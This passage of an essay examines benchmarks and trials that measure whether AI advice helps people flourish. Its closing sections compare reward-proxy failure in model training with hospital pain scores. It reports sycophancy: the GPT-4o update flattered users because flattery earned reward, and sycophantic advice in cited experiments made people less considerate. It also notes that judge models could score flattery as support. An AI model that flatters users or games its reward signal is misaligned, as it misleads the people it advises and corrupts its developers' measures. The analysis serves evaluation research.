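The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on the seven dimensions. The best model was o3 with 72, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 68 and Grok 3 with 67. None reached the target of 90, which the researchers admit is somewhat arbitrary. Models averaged 81 on finances and 35 on faith. If the benchmark had used only Harvard's six dimensions, o3 would have scored 78.

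Some of the scores have little to do with flourishing. GPT-4o mini got 34 for character, although the judge gave its advice on character 85. It had answered 6% of the multiple-choice questions about moral situations correctly, while random guessing among four options would get about 25%. A result that far below chance probably reflects the format of the questions more than the model's moral advice.

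A judge model can cheaply check thousands of replies for things that experts recommend, but it can't measure how the advice affects the person who reads it. It may also share the faults of the models it scores. GPT-4o mini was one of the judges here, and a judge trained on human approval could score flattery as support.

### The same answers under a different judge

A judge's score also depends on whose idea of flourishing the judge applies. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) cut the benchmark to 807 questions and scored 20 models under both general and Christian criteria. The models' average fell from 78 under the general criteria to 61 under the Christian ones, although the questions and the method of adding up scores stayed the same.

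| Dimension | General criteria | Christian criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Faith | 79 | 48 |
| Happiness | 82 | 61 |
| Meaning | 74 | 55 |
| Finances | 83 | 67 |
| Relationships | 84 | 73 |
| Character | 66 | 56 |
| Health | 80 | 75 |

One question came from someone struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical model replied that letting go of resentment often helps the person who forgives more than the person who did the harm. The reply scored well on the general criteria but badly on the Christian ones, because it treated forgiveness as a way of coping rather than a moral duty. Grok 4 came joint first on the general criteria and joint eighth on the Christian ones. The two sets of criteria rest on different theories of a good life, so neither ranking is a mistake. The criteria agree most closely about health, where people with different theories can recommend much the same thing.

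Scores also changed when the researchers revised the questions. On the general criteria, o3's score rose from 72 on the original benchmark to 84 on the revised one, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 53 to 65. A developer could easily mistake a 12-point rise for an improvement in the model.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests conversations instead of single replies. One model played a teenager or an adult in conversations of up to six turns with each of the ten models under test. A judge model then checked each conversation for one of 809 behaviours drawn from 26 benchmarks, including Gloo's. Over 48,540 conversations, the tested models showed the helpful behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful ones 53.1% of the time. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour, such as thinking for the student,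 in only 16.3% of conversations.

These figures don't show how often models behave badly in ordinary use, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures. Some of the harms are also debatable. Models lost many of their points on physical health for offering a diagnosis, so a model might have failed for telling the woman with the cramps that she was probably lactose intolerant.

Most of the human experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases. Guessing would produce agreement about half the time, so a fairer figure is the share of the possible improvement over chance:

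κ = (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.67

This is respectable, but it shows only that the judge recognises the listed behaviours. Both the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Claude Sonnet 5, which played the users, were among the ten models under test.

### Asking people how they are

A few trials have measured people's wellbeing directly. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people in the UK. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their wellbeing was no better than the control group's.

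A separate AI system screened every message during the trial, and the researchers judged that only 0.09% might have been harmful. A judge model reading the transcripts would have found the advice safe and practical, but the transcripts could not have shown that following it would bring no extra benefit. The advice may still have been useful. The trial covered a single conversation, and every participant talked to a chatbot, so the conversations about hobbies may have helped people just as much.

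Longer trials haven't found clear benefits either. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either used a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes on most days for three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. They measured attitudes to AI and to advice, but not wellbeing. They cite experiments on sycophantic advice in which people became less willing to act considerately in a conflict and less satisfied with their dealings with other people. In their own pilot, the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional than they needed to be. The researchers noticed this by reading the transcripts and changed the chatbot's instructions before the main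 study.

### Rewarding a nurse and rewarding a model

The nurse with the drowsy patient already wants him to get better. The pain score gives her a second, competing aim, but she can ignore it, argue with her manager or hold back the next dose. Training acts on a model more directly. If flattering replies earn more reward, the model becomes more likely to flatter, even if it can explain what is wrong with flattery.

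During the weekend when GPT-4o was flattering people, it could probably still have written a sound essay on the harm of flattery. Researchers could test for this gap between a model's judgment and its behavior by asking it which of two replies would be better for the user, then checking which kind it writes itself. This failure would be simpler than the pointers problem, since OpenAI had already said plainly what it wanted and then rewarded something else.

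Having a body would not obviously have helped, since the people who decided to launch the model had bodies too, as did the testers who thought it felt off.

The two mistakes spread and were corrected at very different speeds. The pain campaign took about three years to reach the veterans' hospitals and about twenty to lose its official support. OpenAI released its update over two days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company changed the model's instructions that Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Thousands of hospitals applied the pain scores unevenly, and a doctor who thought them foolish could protect her own patients. A chatbot's users have no such doctor to protect them from a bad update. Its developer can withdraw the update from all of them at once, whereas withdrawing the pain scores could not reverse a patient's addiction.

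Correcting a flawed measure also depends on someone noticing the mistake. The April update was so sycophantic that OpenAI saw the problem within days. A milder version might have raised user ratings slightly and stayed in place. Patients harmed by opioids appeared in emergency department and death records, where people with no stake in pain scores counted them. No comparable record exists of people whom a chatbot has encouraged to leave a job or end a friendship.

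*Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for wellbeing, suggests one way to start such a record. Developers would contact consenting users days or weeks after a conversation, ask them standard questions about their lives, and retest models for undue agreement after every update. The paper also suggests eventually training models on the follow-up answers, once researchers have validated them. The answers would be a better training target than a thumbs-up, but they would then become a proxy too, and developers would need another way to check how users were doing.
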